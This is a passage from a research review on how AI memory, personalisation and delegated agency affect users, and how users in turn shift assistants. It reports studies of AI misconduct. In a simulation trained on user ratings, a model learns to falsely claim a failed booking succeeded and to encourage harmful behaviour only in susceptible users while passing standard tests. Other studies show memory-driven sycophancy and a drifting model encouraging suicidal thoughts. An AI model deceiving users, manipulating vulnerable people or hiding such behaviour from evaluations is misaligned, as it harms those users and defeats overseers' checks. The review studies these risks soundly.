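The British trial found few detectable effects of memory and did not test delegated tasks. Other researchers have studied memory, knowledge of a user's personal details and delegated tasks separately. Their experiments on memory and personal details mostly find small effects, and there is very little evidence on whether people grow closer to an assistant that does things for them.

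### The feeling of being remembered

Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, followed 24 university students through up to ten daily conversations, each about five minutes long, with InteLLA, a voice agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. InteLLA searched earlier conversations for relevant passages at every turn, and from the second day it opened with something the student had already talked about. After each session, the students rated ten statements from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the ratings in pairs to score familiarity, comfort with disclosing personal matters, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment.

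Perceived memory, the impression that the agent remembers and understands the user, rose and fell even though the memory software stayed the same. Across 202 pairs of consecutive sessions, Sumida and colleagues found 24 sharp falls and 29 sharp rises, counting a change as sharp if it differed from the average change by more than one standard deviation.

When students enjoyed a session more than usual, they tended to rate the agent's memory higher in the next one (a coefficient of 0.343, after controlling for their previous memory rating). Familiarity and comfort with disclosure also predicted higher memory ratings in the next session (0.290 and 0.268). In the other direction, higher memory ratings predicted more comfort with disclosure in the next session (0.165). This is consistent with a loop in which people open up to an agent that seems to remember them, and so give it more to remember.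 Comfort with disclosure was the only score that rose reliably over the ten sessions.

Perceived memory had almost no direct association with enjoyment in the following session, but was indirectly associated with it through disclosure. The indirect effect was 0.082, the product of the coefficients from memory to later disclosure (0.165) and from disclosure to enjoyment (0.497). However, students rated disclosure and enjoyment in the same questionnaire, so an enjoyable conversation could equally have made them more comfortable disclosing things.

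Every student talked to the version with memory, so the study cannot show what memory caused. Comfort with disclosure might have risen just as much with an agent without memory, because the students got used to it. A change in a student's mood or circumstances could also have raised several ratings over successive days. The sample was small for testing 20 relationships between one session and the next, and the effect of disclosure on later perceived memory was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

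The interviews suggest that it may matter more when an agent forgets something than when it remembers. One student said that after InteLLA forgot her cat's name, she began to treat the conversations as speaking practice rather than as a relationship. One account can't show how common this is, but a controlled experiment could test the effect by making an agent forget selected details.

### Switching memory on and off

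A much larger experiment, reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), did include a comparison without memory. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 people who discussed their personal relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the AI. One kept nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation in both versions that had it.

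Closeness to the AI rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. The averages were 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire profile, and none of the differences was significant. Researchers who tested only the memory version could easily have attributed the rise to memory.

| Outcome | Memory compared with no personalisation | Questionnaire profile compared with no personalisation |
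|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.48 more | No significant difference |
| Comfort with asking an AI for advice | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Comfort with asking a human expert for advice | No significant difference | 0.30 points higher |
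| Agreement that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | 0.22 points lower | 0.15 points lower |

The results for plausible suggestions and for the acceptability of seeking advice are exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. The suggestions came from a task about unusual uses for a household item. Accepting a plausible one may be sensible, so the extra 0.48 is weak evidence of excessive reliance.

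Participants whose assistant had memory may also have revealed slightly more about themselves. An automated count found an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, against 3.04 without personalisation, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. Participants' ratings of how intimate the conversations were did not differ. If the difference in disclosure is real, memory may lead people to disclose more without feeling that they have.

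After the first session, both personalised groups reported less willingness to follow the AI's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a new acquaintance to know so much about them. That could explain the result in the questionnaire group, but the memory group's AI had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers also mention another possible cause, the instructions to personalise replies, which the AI had in both groups. Willingness to follow advice then rose over the five days in all three groups.

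By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people fell in the groups with memory and with no personalisation, but the questionnaire group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. Remembering past conversations cannot be the main cause of the fall, because it was the same in the group with no personalisation as in the memory group. It is also unclear how much of the fall the AI caused, because the study had no comparison group that went without AI.

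The experiment could have missed small effects. The researchers planned it to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, and five days is a short time for a memory to become valuable. But its results agree with those of the month-long British trial.

#### When people compare versions directly

Memory seems to matter more when people can compare an assistant that remembers them with one that doesn't. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 people, mostly students, for personal details such as their favourite comfort food. A week later, each participant watched two videos of Kim, a humanoid robot head, answering the same six prompts. In one, Kim suggested ordering pizza, while in the other it suggested ramen and mentioned that this was the participant's usual comfort meal. Participants rated the second version 0.62 standard deviations more trustworthy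 and 0.56 standard deviations warmer. They found it no more disturbing, but they did not significantly prefer it overall.

This design isolates the effect of the remembered details well, but participants watched a video rather than having a relationship with the assistant. Seeing both versions also draws attention to the difference, whereas someone who has only used a forgetful assistant may not see its forgetfulness as coldness.

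People's beliefs about an assistant's memory may also matter, regardless of what it stores. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) presented a chatbot either as a familiar partner that would remember the user or as a stranger that would forget. Closeness rose from the first session to the second, but the description did not significantly affect participants' desire to continue. Participants who expected to be remembered preferred the chatbot to ask about facts before feelings. The order in which an assistant asks for personal information may therefore affect whether its memory seems attentive or intrusive.

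### What personal facts add to persuasion

An assistant could also use what it knows about someone to change their mind. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for a ten-minute online debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers assigned each participant a topic, such as school uniforms, and a side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

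Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had the personal facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than those who debated a person without the facts (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The proportional rise in probability is smaller, because odds are the number of people who change in this way divided by the number who do not. If 40 of every 100 people agreed more with their opponent after debating a person, the odds would be 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55 people in 100, an increase of 15 percentage points, or a little over a third.

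Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a head-to-head comparison, in which GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The earlier preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported an 81.7% increase in odds. The newsletter *When the machine remembers all about you* calls this an increase in "likelihood", which makes the effect sound considerably larger than it was.

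The contribution of the personal facts is best measured by comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them, because GPT-4 might have been more persuasive than human opponents even without the facts. The original article reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error behind this result in an *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the facts, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. The experiment was too small to tell whether the facts helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

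#### Larger experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure much smaller effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants and tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest added the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it to the model's prompt. Another trained the model on earlier conversations and details such as age and party affiliation. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

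Personalisation had a small effect, moving people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than one point. A model with only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added about 2.3 more. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

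Later experiments support the importance of information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that the AI had persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, which requires no knowledge of the listener.

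*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring as conflicting and cites work by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The format may partly explain the difference. A single message cannot adapt to its reader's response, so a profile provides information that would otherwise be missing. In a conversation, people can explain why they disagree, and even a model with no profile can respond to their reasons.

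### From one conversation to a long relationship

These experiments may underestimate what a long-term assistant could do with personal knowledge. After two years, its memory may contain details more useful than a user's age and political party, such as that she regrets buying her last car, trusts her sister about money and makes impulsive decisions late at night. The persuasion experiments did not test such details, and their participants had no history with the AI that might have led them to trust it.

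Repeated influence could also accumulate. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Suppose an assistant talks with someone once a month, each conversation moves her opinion 10 points in the same direction, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next conversation. The shift would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at just under 17. More frequent conversations could raise that limit, but probably not in proportion, because the assistant would run out of new arguments.

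There are also reasons to expect less influence in everyday life. The researchers told their models to persuade people, whereas someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday usually gets no political argument. Participants rated their opinions a few minutes after hearing the arguments, with no chance to talk to a sceptical friend first. Changing someone's view of an unfamiliar policy may also be easier than persuading them to leave their job. Familiarity with an assistant could even help people recognise its habits and discount its advice, although the five-day experiment on relationship advice showed no sign of this.

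### Delegated tasks and unprompted messages

A user who receives advice still decides whether to act on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that vague instructions give an agent considerable discretion. If a user asks an agent to book a room "somewhere quiet near the station", the agent has to decide what counts as quiet, and the user may not find out that she disagrees until she arrives.

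Most studies of delegation have focused on trust and performance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected the user's trust, how well calibrated that trust was, and how well the user and agent performed together. These results are useful evidence about how people rely on agents, but they do not show how close people feel to them.

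*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examined how 20 students decided how much to trust OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. The study focused on how trust varies with a task's privacy, stakes and reversibility. These matter more once an assistant can act, because a user can ignore a poor suggestion but cannot take back a sent email. Researchers can use a group this small to identify such concerns, but not to estimate precisely how delegation changes trust in general.

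Unprompted messages are more clearly connected with closeness. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports on nine users of Lita, a companion agent that started conversations itself. Six said this was its best feature, and one chose its memory. Users who found Lita more proactive also reported stronger parasocial interaction, the sense of social contact with a character or public figure (a correlation of 0.922). Yet the nine users left 77.6% of its unprompted messages unanswered. The study cannot show that these messages caused the sense of contact, because it had only nine participants and did not test a version of Lita that waited for users to write first. It does suggest that users can like being contacted without wanting to reply.

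An agent can also take the initiative in ways that its user does not want. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a rating study designed to separate this problem from the quality of the agent's work. Participants read four simulated week-long records of an agent handling tasks such as grocery shopping. The agent always gets the task right, but in some records it acts without the approval the user requires, or keeps making suggestions after she has told it to go ahead. Since the results are equally good, any difference in trust should come from how the agent intervenes. However, the guidance for rating trust covers personal attachment as well as competence and reliability, so one overall score cannot separate attachment to the agent from confidence in its work. Participants also only read about an agent acting for someone else, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how much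 they would trust one with their own tasks.

### Practical dependence and emotional attachment

A person may find it hard to leave an assistant because it holds her files, passwords and routines. She may keep using it because it benefits her, so this practical dependence differs from attachment and psychological dependence. A small business owner whose agent sends her invoices might dread losing it for the same reason she would dread losing her accounting software. *When the machine remembers all about you* calls the difficulty of starting again with a new assistant "cognitive lock-in".

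Questionnaires can easily confuse attachment to an assistant with reliance on its records. Someone who agrees that she "would be upset to lose" her assistant may be thinking of its company or of the three weeks it would take to rebuild her records. A better test would be to offer her a replacement with the same files and abilities but a different name and manner, and see whether she still misses the old one.

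An assistant's ability to act for its user could strengthen or weaken her attachment to it. If it deals with a difficult landlord for her, it may seem to be on her side, and she may feel grateful. But an agent that works well in the background gives her fewer reasons to talk to it. Handing over tasks could therefore increase her practical dependence on the assistant while making the relationship feel less personal.

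### An experiment that would isolate agency

No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people assistants that differ only in whether they can act. Akbulut and colleagues also leave the effects of proactive conversation and of access to email and calendars to future research. A suitable trial would need to last months and give everyone the same model, memory and conversational style. Some participants would have an assistant that plans a task and explains each step but leaves them to carry it out, while others would have one that carries out the same plan itself.

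That comparison is flawed because people with the second assistant would also save time, and might like it better simply because they were less tired. A third group could have an assistant that only plans, while a separate program with no name or voice does the work. If people felt closer to the assistant that acts than to the one paired with this program, the cause would be the assistant's own action rather than the convenience. The researchers could also randomly vary unprompted messages within each group to separate the effect of acting from that of making contact.

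Trust and closeness would need separate measures. To test reliance, researchers could plant harmless errors in some plans and count how many participants noticed them. To test wider influence, they could have the assistant give advice on an unrelated subject, such as a disagreement with a friend, and record who followed it. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the study would need about 390 people in each.

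At the end, the researchers could randomly assign participants to keep the assistant's personality but lose its files, or to keep the files and get a new personality. If delegation mainly creates practical dependence, people who had delegated tasks should object more to losing the files than people who had only received plans. If delegation creates attachment, they should also object more to losing the personality.

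## Tests of how users change the assistant

A user can change an assistant's output through what she writes in the current conversation, what software stores about her for later conversations and, more slowly, training on her ratings. These effects are easier to test than effects on people because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a user's history and compare the answers.

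Personalisation can change an answer without making it worse. Suppose a runner's memory profile records that she has a marathon in five weeks, prefers short answers and believes that pain is a sign of progress. She asks whether to do her long run on a sore shin. A well-adapted answer is short, mentions the race date and suggests cycling to keep fit, but still tells her to stop running if the pain gets worse. A sycophantic answer tells her that she knows her own body and should push through. Both draw on the profile, but the sycophantic answer treats her belief about pain as evidence about her shin. One way to tell them apart is to reverse that belief in the profile, ask again and check that the medical advice stays the same, although the tone might reasonably change.

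### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of sycophancy use a single question with no conversation history. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real conversation histories from 38 students at US colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions in one continuous conversation. They sent an average of 90 queries each, on ten different days.

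The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had blamed the poster in all ten cases. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile extracted from that history. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong, and answers that did not were counted as sycophantic. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

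| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

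Jain and colleagues report the changes as percentages, but the figures are percentage points. They code each answer as 0 or 1 and fit a linear regression, so a coefficient of 0.45 means 45 more sycophantic answers in every 100. Gemini's rate therefore rises from 30% to about 75%, not to about 44%, as it would with a relative increase of 45%. The coefficients strictly describe students who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression has separate terms for men and liberals, but none of those terms was significant.

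In Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, a memory profile of a student raised sycophancy far more than the full conversation it came from, even though the profile contained less information about the student. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversation did not. The experiment did not test the profile without the instruction, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

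Some of the effect did not depend on the content of the students' conversations. When the researchers replaced those conversations with unrelated synthetic chats of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's results are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with 38% of the student histories and 55% of the synthetic ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

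#### Mirroring political views

Jain and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own politics. Giving the models a student's conversation history did not, on its own, significantly bring the explanations closer to the student's views.

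The explanations did move closer to the student's political views when the model could work them out. The researchers had each model guess the student's politics, and the student rated the guess from very inaccurate (−2) to very accurate (+2), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a rise in similarity of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign how much a student's questions about coursework or recipes revealed. It suggests that a model needs information about a person to mirror their politics, but often doesn't need it to agree that they did nothing wrong.

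### Stored beliefs

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested how models answer when their memory contains a belief relevant to the question. They gave 18 models short lists of invented memories, followed by 200 questions that called for an objective answer. Another model scored how far each answer deferred to the stored beliefs. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the questions.

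These rates do not estimate how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search program that generated many combinations of memories and questions and favoured those that made a set of models fail. They also counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. With one answer per question, GPT-5.2's rate was 36%. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy questions approximate the risk in deployed products, but this is hard to accept for questions selected this way. The benchmark is more useful for comparing different models, or the same model with and without memory.

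For that second comparison, the researchers put the same 200 questions to five models with the memories removed. Failures fell substantially, but an average of about 30% remained. Some of these failures probably reflect a general tendency to agree. Others may be errors by the judge, which saw the user's memories in both conditions. If a user's profile said they believed open-plan offices improve teamwork, and a model without the profile happened to mention that benefit, the judge could mistake this for deference. The 30% may therefore be too high. The judge could have made the same mistake when the models had the memories, so the exact contribution of memory is uncertain.

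Pulipaka and colleagues also swapped the memories between questions at random, so that a model still had a user profile but not one written to fit the question. On a subset of 50 questions, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The particular beliefs in the memories therefore accounted for most of the failures, whereas Jain and colleagues found that irrelevant text raised sycophancy in some models. The two tests measure different behaviour, since a model needs access to a user's theory of investing to defer to it but can absolve her of blame without knowing anything about her.

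#### Memories in the wrong place

PersistBench also measures cross-domain leakage, in which memories about one part of a person's life inappropriately affect an answer about another. For instance, a model might bring up a user's unhappy schooldays when she asks about a headache. The median failure rate on 200 questions chosen to provoke this was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

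Leaving memories out reduces both sycophancy and leakage, but removes much of the benefit of memory. In one test, software passed on only memories worded similarly enough to the question. At a strict threshold, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and leakage disappeared, but failures on questions where memory should have helped rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the relevant memories preserved most of the benefit and reduced leakage from 50% to 31%. It hardly changed sycophancy, which is unsurprising because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is often highly relevant to questions on that subject.

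### What a memory system leaves out

Bensal and colleagues found that the way software writes memories accounts for much of models' tendency to adopt users' errors. Their simulated users voiced misconceptions about science, medicine or moral questions in conversations of up to four turns per speaker. A model later had access either to the full conversation or to a commercial memory system's notes on it. The table gives GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate, the share of initially correct answers that switched to the user's error.

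| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions had two options and came from a set of stories chosen because people broadly agree on the right answer. With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 answered 55.7% of them correctly, slightly better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of moral sycophancy rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Bensal and colleagues ran these tests in March 2026, and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

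To test whether the notes did worse because they left out the assistant's objections, Bensal and colleagues changed how the assistant had behaved in the original conversation. With Zep, the later sycophancy rate was 24.8% when the assistant had been supportive and 15.7% when it had challenged the user's moral error. With Mem0, the rates were almost the same (43.7% and 42.1%), which suggests that Mem0's notes rarely included the challenge. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user responded to the challenge by admitting her mistake, but a user who changed her mind without saying so would not get this benefit.

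Memory could also correct the model, since the notes moved it towards the user's view whether or not that view was true. When the user was right and the model was at first wrong, the memory systems led it to the correct answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of scientific ones.

#### Changing the notes

Bensal and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce sycophancy with Mem0. They also checked whether each one harmed the model's ability to answer questions about long past conversations.

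| Version of memory | Sycophancy on moral questions | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Notes drawn from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries were about as short as the notes, so shortening a conversation does not by itself cause the problem. It matters more whether the shortened version keeps the assistant's side and the surrounding context. Even so, the rate with summaries was about twice the 6.1% rate with the full conversation in this set of runs.

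Neither of the two better methods is ready for a product. To make Mem0 record the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the notes sometimes attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, which would become a problem over months of use. But the experiment shows that memory can be made less sycophantic without becoming less useful for recall.

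### Adviser or debating partner

The effect of personal information also depends on what the user asks the model to do. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can be agreeable. Affective alignment concerns tone, such as empathy and validation of the user's feelings, while epistemic alignment concerns whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position. In the earlier example, a sympathetic tone towards the injured runner would be affective alignment, and accepting her theory of pain would be epistemic alignment.

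Kelley and Riedl tested nine models with and without a short description of an invented user, including age, education and personality. A judge model read the two answers in random order and picked the one that showed more of a given quality. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the answer written with it 50% of the time.

On open-ended requests for advice, the judge found the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 26.8%. Models given information about the user more often questioned whether she had identified the right problem. Personal information made the models less independent in debates, where the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs, even though the description of the user contained no new argument.

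In a longer test, one model, Qwen3 235B, defended a position through ten rounds of objections. It abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on. Adding a description of its opponent did not significantly increase how often it did so, but basing the objections on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. Users who argue from their own lives may therefore be more likely to change a model's position than those who argue in general terms. Language models played both sides, so the test does not show how well real users would do.

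Kelley and Riedl also used dilemmas from the Reddit forum in which the author was at fault. Personal descriptions made the answers more validating but did not consistently change how the models assigned responsibility. Jain and colleagues found large increases in answers that assigned no blame, but they used memory profiles from real conversations and told the models to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions and gave no such instruction. Telling a model to personalise may therefore do more harm than telling it who the user is, though no experiment here varied the two separately.

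### Persona drift

A user can also change the character that a model plays. Developers train a model to respond as a helpful AI assistant, although it can imitate many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied persona drift, in which a model moves away from the assistant character during a conversation.

To measure drift, they had three openly available models answer the same 240 questions in 275 different roles, from consultant to ghost. They recorded the models' activations in these roles and when the models answered normally. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for normal answers gives a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which is a list of numbers, like a steering vector. To find where a reply lies on the axis, they multiply each of its activations by the matching number and add up the results.

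If the axis had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, a reply with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A later reply with activations of 1 and 0 would score 0.6, placing it further from the trained character.

#### Which conversations cause it

Lu and colleagues used other language models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models tested all stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

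Individual messages showed a similar pattern. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model in character. It moved away from that character when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience felt like, or asked it to write in a particular voice. People might say many of these things to an AI they regard as a companion.

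The content of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, a steady drift may partly reflect the user's messages becoming more personal, and a practical question might bring the model back.

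In a separate test, replies further from the assistant end of the axis tended to precede more harmful answers to a later request (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But leaving the assistant character is not harmful in itself, because the role the model takes on also matters. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from the assistant character until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

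Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping. When an activation's position on the axis falls below a set minimum, software adds just enough of the axis to raise it to that minimum. In the two-number example, a minimum of 1.5 would leave the first reply unchanged and raise the second from 0.6 to 1.5. In two models, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to defeat safety training, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Because those prompts were deliberate attacks, the result is weaker evidence about users who gradually get into trouble by confiding in a chatbot.

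The simulated users may have been more persistent or more dramatic than real ones. The conversations also had no memory between sessions, so they don't show whether drift carries over from one day to the next. A memory profile that stores details of the AI's own identity, as the one in the British trial did, could plausibly carry some of it forward.

### Training on users' ratings

A user's influence through memory affects only her own conversations, but training on her ratings can spread that influence to other people's. Users' ratings, such as a thumbs up, are free and reflect what customers like, unlike the judgements of paid raters.

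In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what training on user feedback might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

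Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another scenario, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, rewarded the model for encouraging them, and it learned to do so.

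Users are unlikely to all reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy scenario with a mixed population. Most simulated users gave higher ratings to responsible advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. Other differences between the users' descriptions also served as cues, so the effect did not depend on describing the minority as gullible.

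Such targeting is hard to detect with averages. If 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and the model harms only them, 98% of its conversations look normal. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Training and personalisation can reinforce each other. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. When users rate answers, their conversations or memory profiles give the model cues about who they are, and training on their ratings can teach it to use those cues. The model may then treat users differently depending on their profiles.

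#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from safety training into the model's training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, although they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the harmful behaviour had gone.

Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to detect.

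No real people took part, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce targeted manipulation under those conditions, but it does not show that any company's training has done so. The researchers also rewarded the model over only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to be informative, so the study did not test the gradual preference changes in Carroll and colleagues' mathematical models.

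OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a change in sycophancy can reach the public in a major product, but its resemblance to the simulation does not show that the two had the same cause. To separate the effect of user ratings from that of other changes in an update, researchers would need to compare versions trained with and without those ratings. To isolate the effect of memory, they would need to test each version with memory on and off, and report results for vulnerable users as well as the average.

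## Conversation logs and personal accounts

In January 2023, a software engineer wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had fallen in love with a chatbot within days. He had worked in technology for more than ten years, had studied AI safety, and had thought of language models as little more than autocomplete. Kirk and colleagues' 2025 essay opens with his story, and the post is read aloud in *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

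One user set up a "girlfriend" called Charlotte on a website where people create their own AI characters. They mostly discussed philosophy, for hours without a break, and he came to prefer these conversations to talking with almost anyone he knew. When the character asked whether it was ethical to keep it confined for his entertainment, he felt guilty. He began planning a new system with a better memory, which he would train on their conversations. He stopped being captivated only when he restarted the chat from the same prompt and the character described how it manipulated people.

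He had helped to create the partner he fell for by rating replies and, when one made no sense, generating new ones until one impressed him. Charlotte also had very little persistence. The model lost track of things he had said half an hour earlier, and pasting in summaries of old conversations did not help much. Someone can therefore become attached to an AI that barely remembers them. In his case, he began to want Charlotte to have a better memory after he had become attached.

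A single account can establish that this kind of attachment happens, and this one is also evidence that knowing how language models work does not reliably prevent it. But one account cannot show how common the experience is or what caused it. The engineer had just come out of a relationship and was depressed after a bad year, so he may have been unusually ready to become attached. He also wrote to warn others, and he chose what to include. Logs are less subject to this selection because they preserve what each side wrote.

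### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Some responded to a survey seeking volunteers for research on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every log contains delusions because of how they chose the sample.

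The logs contain 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. One person supplied 31% of the messages, and five people supplied one conversation each. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages with an identifiable model.

Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot is sentient. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context. The table shows the results for six of the codes. Each share is the percentage of messages from that side of the conversation, averaged over participants.

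| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Participants with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 of 19 |
| User claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 20.6% | 19 of 19 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 of 19 |
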